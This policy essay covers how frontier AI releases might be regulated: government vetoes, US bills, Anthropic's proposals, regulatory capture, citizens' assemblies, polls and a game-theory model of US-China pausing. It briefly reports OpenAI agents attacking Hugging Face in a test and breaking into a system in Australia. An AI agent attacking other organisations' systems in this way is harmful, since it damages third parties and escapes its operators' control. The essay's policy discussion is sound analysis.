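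This is Anthropic's account, and the government may have had evidence that it did not share with the company. But the episode suggests that the US government already has a veto in practice. A president who wants to stop a model can apparently find a legal power to do it, and that power came without a published standard, a duty to give reasons or a prior hearing. The order also came after launch, although Anthropic says that the US government, the UK institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours in the preceding weeks trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. A proper procedure might have used that work to reach a decision before customers relied on the model.

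### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced on 23 July with co-sponsors from both parties, would create a limited procedure. Developers of the most capable models would have to publish information about them, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to licensed verifiers. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes licensed verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies close gaps in their safeguards early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". If Fathom reads the bill correctly, officials could not use their strongest power until a catastrophe was imminent.

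The bill could also remove stronger state laws. The office of Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, said it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A related proposal would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, and Congress could renew the ban. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December, but called the process "frustratingly slow".

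Senate negotiators went further in September. Their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters). By contrast, FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* describes a bill that would give CAISI a firmer legal basis but have it write only voluntary standards.

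None of these proposals has become law, and any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. They say it is unclear what AI legislation the Democrats will pursue, and that the states may move faster.

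### Amodei's aviation model

Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed treating frontier models somewhat like aircraft. Until then Anthropic had mostly supported laws that made developers disclose their tests. Amodei wrote that the risks had been too unclear in 2023 and 2024 for stricter rules, but that Mythos Preview's hacking abilities had changed this. He proposed that an outside body test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas, the government could block the release or reverse it.

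Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which accompanied the essay, fills in the details. The rules would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. It would have to publish a report on its models' risks at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of the report. A government agency could then act in four situations:

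- The developer has not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe that the safeguards did not remove.

The agency could seek fines, bar the developer from releasing more models until it fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

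An airline can't carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it. But under Anthropic's framework, the fourth situation concerns models "as deployed", and the ordinary remedy is to stop the next release, so a dangerous first model could reach the public before the agency had a reason to act. Policymakers could fix this by requiring the evaluation to finish before launch, which would fit the essay's comparison with aviation better than the framework does. The framework presents its enforcement measures as options and suggests that a government might begin with the milder ones.

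### The five principles of November

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese news article, sets out his five principles for legislation:

1. Developers must assess the risks when they start to train a new frontier model and when they begin to use it internally, as well as when they release it. They must also disclose serious incidents.
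2. A government agency or an authorised third party must test models and audit developers. Under a clear procedure, the authorities can halt a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to society is unacceptable.
3. Developers must admit independent evaluators with access close to an employee's.
4. A developer must wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency can extend the wait.
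5. Safety and security standards rise with a model's capabilities. The authorities can halt training or deployment if a model does not meet the standard for its level.

The main improvement since June is that the government's power would also cover training and internal use. In June it covered only deployment, so it could not have stopped the July test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

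The waiting period is meant to keep AI from improving itself faster than people can follow. *Anthropic* (2026), an article in the Greek business outlet Oikonomikos Tachydromos, quotes Amodei comparing it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. If each new model has to wait 90 days before it can help build its successor, there can be at most about four such steps a year, however capable the models become. A 60-day wait allows six. Anthropic is trying out a voluntary 14-day wait on its own models, which would allow 26 steps and so limit the pace much less. The wait still gives researchers two weeks to study a new model first, and the company exempts safety and security work.

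Mowshowitz supports most of this but asks who would decide whether a risk assessment was good enough. He thinks a company could write a report that met the legal requirements but revealed little. Anthropic already has one document for California's law and another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that guides its own decisions. An agency could insist on seeing the assessment that executives actually used, but it would need people inside the company to know whether it had received the right one. Embedded evaluators are therefore more useful when they work with a regulator than on their own.

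### What does Anthropic gain?

A legal veto would bind Anthropic's rivals as well as Anthropic. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was delaying its next training run, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay. A compulsory waiting period would slow Google too. Anthropic has already accepted evaluators from METR, so it would have less to change than a developer that has accepted none. Anthropic would also benefit from rules that made officials explain their decisions, because it lost two models for almost three weeks under an official order, although Amodei published his June proposals two days before that order arrived.

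Other parts of the plan would burden Anthropic. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, while many companies would prefer one national rule. He also wants developers to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they obeyed every safety regulation. A company that only wanted protection from lawsuits and stricter state laws would have asked for the opposite.

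A proposal like this is weak evidence of its author's motives, because a sincere company and a calculating one could both support it. It is better evidence of which rules developers can tolerate. Anthropic knows what tests, audits and delays cost, and it evidently believes it could stay in business under these rules. That counts against the claim that any government veto would end frontier AI development in the United States. But rules that a leading company can tolerate may still be too weak to protect the public or too expensive for a newcomer.

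### Do officials know enough?

A regulator would have to compete with developers for expert staff. Hatheway writes that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that almost 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, where pay is higher than universities can offer. Governments also struggle to match private pay. An agency without its own experts would have to rely on the developer's claims or block models because it did not understand them.

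Understaffing can also turn a strict rule into a formality. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed a deadline, for example because it had too few staff, the developer could release the model anyway.

Few companies develop frontier models, however, so examining those models is more manageable than inspecting every factory or restaurant. Suppose five companies each submit four models a year, and a team needs six weeks to examine one. That is 120 team-weeks of work, which would require about three teams working 46 weeks a year. The agency would need spare teams because releases tend to come close together, and the teams would be expensive, but it could plausibly employ that many. The Institute for Security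 and Technology suggests that with roughly five developers to examine, government assessors might even be faster than a new industry of private assessors.

Officials also have some knowledge that developers lack. Intelligence agencies know which foreign groups are trying to get dangerous tools, and public agencies know more about the defences of hospitals and power grids. A regulator can notice that a company has skipped a test, or that its safety case relies on repairs nobody has made, without being able to build a model. If officials know too little, that is a reason to hire more of them and make developers supply evidence, but also to be wary of giving a weak agency a broad veto today.

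### Can anyone write the rules yet?

In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (February 2026), Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, doubted that policymakers could write a good standard for the safety or security of frontier models. He thinks technologists will probably have to discover the best safeguards, and that AI itself will change which safeguards are possible. A bad rule could make developers less safe by forcing them to spend time on the wrong precautions.

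Even so, Ball wants outsiders to check companies' safety claims. He points out that laws in California and New York require developers to publish their safety plans but assign nobody to check whether developers follow them. He compares this to requiring Walmart to publish its accounts without an audit, which would do little to reassure investors. For now, he would let developers choose their safeguards and have private auditors, under public supervision, verify that companies keep their promises.

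Amodei has had a similar difficulty with Anthropic's own policy. He writes that when a company fixes a detailed list of requirements in advance, it can easily put 95% of its compliance effort into requirements that turn out to matter very little, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. A company can rewrite its policy in weeks, but Congress may take years to amend a statute.

A law could set the goal and leave the tests to an agency that can revise them. Anthropic's framework would have the agency review at least once a year which developers the rules cover, and the FRONTIER Act would let verifiers improve their methods without asking Congress. Officials also need less foresight to block a release than to list required safeguards, because they only have to judge the model in front of them. But they need some standard for that judgement. "Unacceptable risk" could mean almost anything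 without a probability or an example attached, and if a regulator decided case by case, companies wouldn't know what it would allow.

Ball wrote before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and before the attack on Hugging Face. Those events made particular dangers easier to name, especially in cybersecurity. They provided less evidence about which safeguards work, so his argument against detailed technical rules still applies. It is much weaker against a rule that, if a developer's latest test let agents attack another company, an outsider must check the repairs before the developer starts a similar test.

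### Who would the regulator serve?

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that industries often seek regulation because the state can keep out their competitors. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board's creation in 1938, though many had applied.

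Stigler's explanation depends on who has a reason to pay attention. Suppose a rule is worth $1 billion to each of five companies and costs 300 million people $20 each. The public loses $6 billion and the companies gain only $5 billion. But each company would spend millions on lobbyists to get the rule, while few people would spend an afternoon trying to save $20.

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made this kind of objection to Amodei's November essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he said that companies rich enough to employ large numbers of lawyers would write the rules and then keep others out. There is some reason to worry, because Amodei has had meetings that a start-up founder is unlikely to get. Görgen reports that he dined alone with Trump the day before he took suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risk to John Thune, the Senate majority leader.

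Anthropic's thresholds would exempt almost every start-up. The burden would fall hardest on companies trying to join the leaders, because fixed costs take a larger share of their smaller budgets. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 5% of a $1 billion research budget but only 0.25% of a $20 billion one. Public funding for evaluations could reduce this difference, as could charging each developer in proportion to its revenue.

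If governments left the industry alone, its leaders could still write the rules. According to Görgen, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to set up their own standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027. A public agency at least has to answer to courts and legislators, and smaller companies can challenge its decisions. Stigler's theory is a reason to design the agency carefully and to distrust any rule that limits the number of developers, but it does not show that an agency would be worse than a private body run by the leading companies.

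### A government that wants the technology

The regulator may also belong to a government that wants powerful AI for itself. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense disagreed over the military's use of Claude under a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic refused to let the military use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to force the company to cooperate under a law meant for wartime production, and to declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, a label normally meant for suppliers with links to foreign adversaries.

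Anthropic refused, and at the end of February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products and Hegseth applied the label. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

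The department had a respectable argument. Elected governments normally decide how to defend their countries, and many people would not want a software company to have a veto over military policy. But the government wanted a developer's restrictions removed, and it used its power as a customer to punish the company for keeping them. An official with authority over releases could likewise approve a model with weak safeguards because the army wanted it, or delay the next model from a company that had annoyed the president. The Fable 5 order came less than four months after this quarrel. No public proof connects the two, but without published reasons the government can't easily dispel the suspicion.

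More capable AI could make this danger worse. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* observes that soldiers and civil servants limit what a president can do, because they have their own values and interests. If obedient AI systems did their work, a president would need fewer people to cooperate. The article proposes requiring Congress's consent before the government deploys AI in major roles, roughly as the Senate confirms senior officials. Amodei likewise writes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and that both need checks on their power.

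Being unregulated did not protect companies from political pressure in 2026, which weakens the case against regulation that is often drawn from these arguments. The government could still use contracts, procurement rules and export controls against them. A narrow statute could protect a developer from some of this pressure if it also stopped officials from using those older powers instead.

### How to limit the power

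Anthropic's framework includes several protections against abuse. It would limit the agency to the four named risks, which would keep officials from blocking a model because they disliked the political opinions in its output. The agency would have to treat equally capable models alike, whichever company built them, and a developer could ask a court for a fast review. A stricter option would let the agency act only by suing the developer, so a judge would decide. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could impose a temporary order that would expire unless a court upheld it by a deadline.

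Published reasons would make the other protections easier to enforce, because a court or a rival developer can't check for equal treatment without knowing the grounds for a decision. Some evidence would have to stay secret, such as a description of how to defeat a model's safeguards, which would help criminals. Officials could show it to the judge and the developer and publish a summary. In June, Anthropic asked for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts"; by its account, the letter it got had no details.

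Amodei's essay adds an unusual protection, that any person or organisation facing government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's own. A frontier developer would almost always have that access, but a small company or a citizen challenging the regulator's decision might not.

Anthropic also suggests that the agency should be able to act only on the four violations Anthropic lists, not on its own assessment of the risk. That would make arbitrary bans harder, but it would leave much of the decision to the evaluator. The developer would usually have chosen that evaluator, since the framework suggests random assignment mainly for high-stakes cases. If the evaluator missed a danger that government experts had found, the agency would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access. It would be safer to let the agency rely on its own tests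 if it published the evidence and had to convince a court.

The regulator should also be separate from the agencies that buy, promote or use AI, for the same reason Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission. Neither of the obvious American candidates is separate in this way. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists largely to help American business. Hatheway reports that the administration considered having the National Security Agency help oversee the review of new models. The NSA breaks into foreign computers to gather intelligence, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. The NSA could still give the regulator secret evidence about threats without having a vote.

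Legislators would also have to decide what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. Letting the developer go ahead would reward it for submitting a complicated model late, but making it wait would let an idle or hostile regulator block a model without giving a reason. The rule could depend on whether the developer can reverse the release. The developer could give selected customers access once the deadline had passed, since it could withdraw the model if the regulator later found a problem. It would have to wait for a decision before publishing the weights of a model in one of the four risk areas, but it could ask a court to order the regulator to decide.

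## What say should the public and other countries have?

A national regulator answers, at best, to the voters of one country. But a long-standing principle in democratic theory holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin examined how far this principle extends in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007). Whom a decision affects depends on which option wins, and that depends partly on who votes, so the outcome can't be used to determine who gets a vote. Goodin concluded that the principle is coherent only if it includes everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which on most questions means nearly everyone in the world.

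Decisions about frontier AI could affect almost everyone in the world, unlike a town's choice of bus route. If the US government decides whether to release a model, there are about 23 people abroad for every American, and none of them can vote that government out. Goodin considered substitutes for a worldwide vote, such as limiting a state's power to harm outsiders or making it compensate them. Compensation could work for a cyberattack on a foreign hospital, but not for a catastrophe that leaves nobody alive to pay or receive it.

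Philosophers also disagree about how much of a say each person should have. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* explains that some want everyone affected to have an equal chance of taking part, while others want influence in proportion to each person's stake. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that if the right to take part comes from having interests, it is not obvious why the right should be equal. The answer may depend on the risk. Everyone could die in a global catastrophe, which supports an equal say, but a translator has more to lose than a plumber from a model that translates perfectly.

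A narrower principle would give a say only to people who are subject to the law. An American licensing law would bind American developers but not a farmer in Kenya, so the farmer would have no say. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties even in the best version of this principle and argue that the broader principle is needed to supplement it.

### What Americans tell pollsters

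A worldwide vote is impractical, so opinion polls are the cheapest way to find out what people want. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026.

| Pollster and dates | Sample | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI in the country moving too quickly, too slowly or about right? | Too quickly 59%, about right 33%, too slowly 6% |
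| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should AI companies do about the speed of research and development? | Stop 12%, slow down 43%, keep the current pace 37%, speed up 7% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down work on powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, keep the current pace, or go faster? | Stop 30%, slow down 47%, current pace 14%, faster 5% |
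| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI technology developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, not fast enough 8% |
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | Too quickly 71%, about right 21%, too slowly 1% |

Concern about the pace of AI is consistent across the polls and crosses party lines. Democrats were more worried than Republicans in all four polls that published a party breakdown, but in three of them most Republicans also said AI was moving too fast. In the fourth, by CBS, 41% of Republicans wanted companies to stop or slow down.

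The size of the majority is much less certain. The CBS and Quinnipiac polls were about a week apart, yet 55% of respondents chose stopping or slowing down in the CBS poll and 77% did in the Quinnipiac poll. The margins of error, 2.5 and 3.5 points, are too small to explain that gap. News about OpenAI's agents may have changed some minds that week, but the wording probably mattered more, because only Quinnipiac gave respondents a reason to slow down.

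Earlier polls had similar results. Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, and 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. That October the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, published a poll of 2,000 adults. In that poll, 64% said developers should not build superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable, according to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

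All of these polls left out the 96% of humanity who live outside the United States. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. The median across countries was 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. People therefore trusted the two countries that lead in building frontier AI less than they trusted the EU to regulate it.

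A poll can't settle how much AI development should slow down, or what people would give up to slow it. Someone who tells CBS that companies should slow down might change her mind if Chinese developers carried on, or if the delay postponed a treatment she needed. Most respondents also haven't heard the evidence for and against a particular release. Nor can a poll give the people the public trusts the authority to decide. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry to set limits on AI, but independent experts have no power to set them.

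### Choosing a public by lot

A citizens' assembly is meant to show what people would want if they had time to study the question. Organisers usually invite thousands of households at random, then draw members by lot from those who accept, so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and region. Members hear from experts and campaigners, question them, and discuss the evidence in small groups with trained facilitators. They then vote on recommendations to a government or parliament. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* counts more than 1,000 such deliberative processes worldwide.

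*Reimagining Democracy for AI* argues that an assembly is legitimate because it resembles the population far more closely than an elected parliament does. People who follow the assembly in the media can also watch others like themselves learn about the subject and reach conclusions they did not expect. The resemblance is imperfect, because people who accept the invitation may be more interested in politics than those who don't.

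Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens shows what the method can achieve. In 2017 it recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, an issue politicians had avoided for decades. In a 2018 referendum, 66% of voters agreed.

In September 2026 the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed a global assembly for AI. Their essay in Noema, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, starts from two races, one between companies and one between the United States and China. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules. If the two countries could slow down together, the companies would lose this excuse.

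Landemore and Tang think both races resemble a stag hunt, a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. They would all rather share the stag, so a hunter goes after the hare only if he stops trusting the others. Similarly, a country that trusted its rivals would do better by slowing down with them than by racing ahead.

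This kind of trust requires verification and a witness everyone believes. Embedded evaluators could do some of the verification, but Landemore and Tang argue that these evaluators can't reassure a rival government while companies hire them and set the risk thresholds. Landemore and Tang want the witness to be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. A 1,000-member assembly proportional to population would have about 40 American, 170 Chinese and 180 Indian members.

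The assembly's independence could be an advantage, since neither Washington nor Beijing would accept the other's regulator as a neutral judge. The assembly could judge what pace was acceptable, but ordinary citizens can't tell whether a data centre is secretly training a model, so technical inspectors would have to establish whether anyone was exceeding that pace.

A month earlier, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* had set out a three-stage plan. First, chatbots that each already reach about a billion people would ask the public what AI should do and never do, and produce a draft statement within months. Participants would then discuss the draft with one another online. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would send their conclusions to a global assembly, which could confirm or replace the earlier text. If time ran short,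 the world would at least have the first draft.

### When the company asks the questions

AI companies have already run several large consultations, which Landemore describes as evidence that the method can work.

| Consultation | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a chatbot to follow |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | Ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants | Ways to collect the public's views on AI |
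| Meta's Community Forums, 2022–2024 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries at first, and over 1,000 in each of two later forums | Harassment in virtual reality, then the behaviour of chatbots |
| Anthropic's AI interviewer, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 users of Claude in 159 countries | How people use AI and what they hope to do with it |

Anthropic trained an experimental model on the principles that the public had chosen and found it less biased in some areas than a model trained on the company's own principles. It later added one of the public's principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models, the document that guides how they behave. But in January 2026 it published a new constitution written by a small internal team, with advice from some outside experts and the model itself. Landemore, who advised OpenAI's programme, says that it also fell far short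 of what the company could have supported.

In each case, the company chose the question and decided what to do with the answers. Garrison Lovely, who writes the newsletter Obsolete, calls this little more than "dressed up 'market research'". That is too harsh on the 2023 experiment, since customers in market research rarely get to rewrite a product's principles. His criticism fits the choice of questions better, because the companies asked how a chatbot should behave and none asked whether to release the next model.

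### Could an assembly do the job?

The public may be able to make sound decisions about AI even though most people know very little about how it works. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) supports this with an example from Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 the city had to decide whether Harvard could build a laboratory for splicing genes, and some people feared the research would cause a plague. The city appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer, who questioned scientists for months. They allowed the research under safeguards similar to those leading scientists had recommended, and Cambridge became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

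In choosing those safeguards, the residents could draw on precautions that scientists had already worked out for gene-splicing laboratories, but AI researchers disagree about which safeguards work. The Cambridge case is therefore better evidence that lay people can understand expert testimony than that they can fill gaps in it.

Expertise also doesn't settle who should decide. The philosopher David Estlund calls the view that it does the "expert/boss fallacy", as Rost (2026) recounts in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. A doctor may know best what an operation would do, but that doesn't entitle her to operate on a patient who refuses.

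Assemblies are slow, and a developer may release several models while an assembly is still hearing evidence. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests convening one assembly in advance to set limits on how officials can respond to an emergency, and another afterwards to review whether they acted properly. For example, the first assembly might decide how much disruption to hospitals or banks would justify switching off a model that millions of people use, and officials could then apply that rule within hours.

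Whoever chooses the experts and writes the briefing papers can also steer the members. Organisers can reduce this risk by letting opponents of AI, as well as developers, nominate witnesses. The first stage of Landemore's plan is more vulnerable, because the companies' own chatbots would ask the questions and summarise the answers. She cites an investigation by The Economist, which found that the values of 25 leading models were often more extreme than the average person's in the 88 countries it compared. She suggests having several models debate, to put their disagreements on record, but admits that a few companies would still control them all. Those companies would be running a consultation about their own power. Starting with her second stage would be safer, even if it took longer.

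The hardest problem is enforcement. In 2019 and 2020, 150 French citizens drew up proposals on climate change, which President Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". He later rejected some, and parliament weakened others. Landemore compares a global AI constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce, though governments that ignore it hurt their reputations. She adds that countries that refuse to join could lose access to joint research or chip supplies. That threat might work against a small country, but it is less likely to work against the United States, which dominates the design of advanced chips.

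An assembly has more power if a law determines what happens after it decides. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 Americans, who would study AI for three months and serve for two years. They would choose three model constitutions, and federal purchasing would give companies a financial reason to care about the choice. However, the council could only choose among texts written by others, many of them at AI companies. Ireland's method was stronger because a referendum could change the law.

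Some scholars think assemblies get too much attention. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* objects that writers on AI and democracy concentrate on deliberation and selection by lot, and neglect political conflict between organised groups. Protests, strikes and elections can put pressure on a company that does not intend to convene an assembly. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have called on the US government to support an international slowdown, and their employers may find them harder to ignore than 1,000 members of the public.

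### Who decided to build it?

In September, a CBS interviewer asked Amodei whether he would give his company's technology to the government. He said he would give it to "the right combination of governments", according to a transcript in Obsolete. He feared that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could. He was unsure about handing it over entirely, but favoured some kind of oversight or joint governance by democratically elected governments. He said this would be "the work of years".

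Democracies in a group could correct one another's abuses, as the European Union did when it grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did. But the seven wealthy democracies of the G7 have only about a tenth of the world's people. Adding India would raise that share to more than a quarter but still leave out China, which has its own frontier developers.

Lovely argues, more basically, that a democratic process for a technology as important as Amodei expects AI to be would begin by asking whether to build it, and that Amodei has made that decision for everyone else. He also points out that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist long before the joint governance Amodei favours, since Amodei has written that it could arrive as soon as next year.

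Amodei says he has consistently argued that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. He could add that no country held a vote before inventing the car or the internet, though few of those inventors thought their work might cause human extinction. Lovely goes beyond the evidence when he says that no public would vote to build AI that can replace human labour. In the CBS poll, 80% chose slowing down or keeping the current pace, and only 12% wanted development to stop. But nobody told the respondents that companies were trying to replace their labour, so the poll doesn't settle whether he is right. Although development has already started, a vote could still decide whether AI systems may design their own successors.

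### Washington, Beijing and the United Nations

The governments of the United States and China together represent about a fifth of humanity. They began high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at a 2024 meeting in Switzerland, Chinese officials treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical concern and turned the discussion to American export controls. The two governments still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

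After a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also plan a channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two governments to share good practices for testing advanced models before release.

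These plans are still vague. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. No US federal law requires companies to report them. OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia, an American ally, about its agent's break-in there, so a warning to Beijing might not come any faster.

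China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's call to slow down by warning that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026). The ministry was responding partly to his request that the United States keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. That suspicion is easy to understand when a proposal combines joint restraint with a wider American lead.

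The United Nations has a much broader membership but less power. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and other groups. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel summarises evidence each year but does not prescribe policy, and its mandate excludes military AI. The Assembly scheduled the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Countries without a frontier developer can use both bodies to get information and object to what others are doing, but neither body can inspect a company or stop a model.

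### When would two rivals both pause?

Roussel and colleagues use game theory to show that a country that pauses wouldn't always lose to its rival, contrary to what critics of a pause often say. The group includes philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium and people from the Future of Life Institute. In their model, two states each choose either to race towards superintelligence or to pause temporarily and put safety first before continuing. A state that races is more likely to get there first, but if it does, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both sides.

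A safe win is worth 1. Suppose that losing is worth 0, that a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good (−1), and that the states are equally capable. With a moderate amount of uncertainty about the technology (0.2 on the model's scale), racing against a rival that has paused raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 68%. Its average payoffs are then:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
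| State pauses | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| State races | 0.48 | 0.28 |

This is a stag hunt, in which each state does best by copying its rival, but both would prefer to pause together. With these payoffs, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 70% likely to do the same. If a catastrophe were twice as bad, a likelihood of about 6% would be enough.

The worse a catastrophe would be, the easier it is to agree. For equal rivals on these assumptions, the result depends on the cost of a catastrophe relative to the value of winning:

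- Below about 0.76, both race, because a head start is worth the danger. Roussel and colleagues call this Preemption.
- Between 0.76 and 2.16, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause. They call this Trust.
- Above 2.16, each pauses whatever the other does. They call this Safe Harmony.

A fourth situation, Subversion, can arise when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 73% of the time if both paused, and the harm from a catastrophe is again 1. The leader then prefers to pause whatever the weaker state does, but the weaker state races because it has little to lose. It joins the pause only if the harm exceeds about 1.57.

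An opinion article in The New Indian Express applies the model to Amodei's September essay. It argues that he expects Subversion and wants to use export controls to keep China behind, although in the model the weaker state stops only when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe. The formulas strengthen this criticism, because a wider gap raises the level of fear at which the weaker state would pause. Amodei could reply that a large lead gives the United States time to be careful whether or not China cooperates. The article adds that export controls aimed at China would also slow countries such as India.

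Sharing the benefits would make a pause easier to agree on. If the loser still got 0.3, equal rivals could agree to pause once the harm from a catastrophe reached about 0.23, compared with 0.76 when the winner takes everything. Agreement is hardest in the winner-takes-all case, which is the one Trump described when he said "whoever wins AI, wins."

The model comes from a preprint, and two of its co-authors work for an organisation that wants to ban superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% figure by drawing on surveys of researchers, who disagree widely. At 5%, equal rivals would need to put the harm of a catastrophe at about 1.2 before they could agree. Roussel and colleagues also assume that a pause removes the danger completely and that each state chooses only once. They expect that adding more states would make a pause harder.

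*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, the game ends when the first state deploys advanced AI, and a failure ruins both sides. Each state would suffer the same catastrophe whichever caused it, so fear of the catastrophe gives neither a reason to let the other go first. But in the KU Leuven model, a state that pauses can still win, and if it does, nobody faces the danger. Whether fear leads to restraint therefore depends partly on whether a careful state still has a reasonable chance of winning.

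### What each side can check

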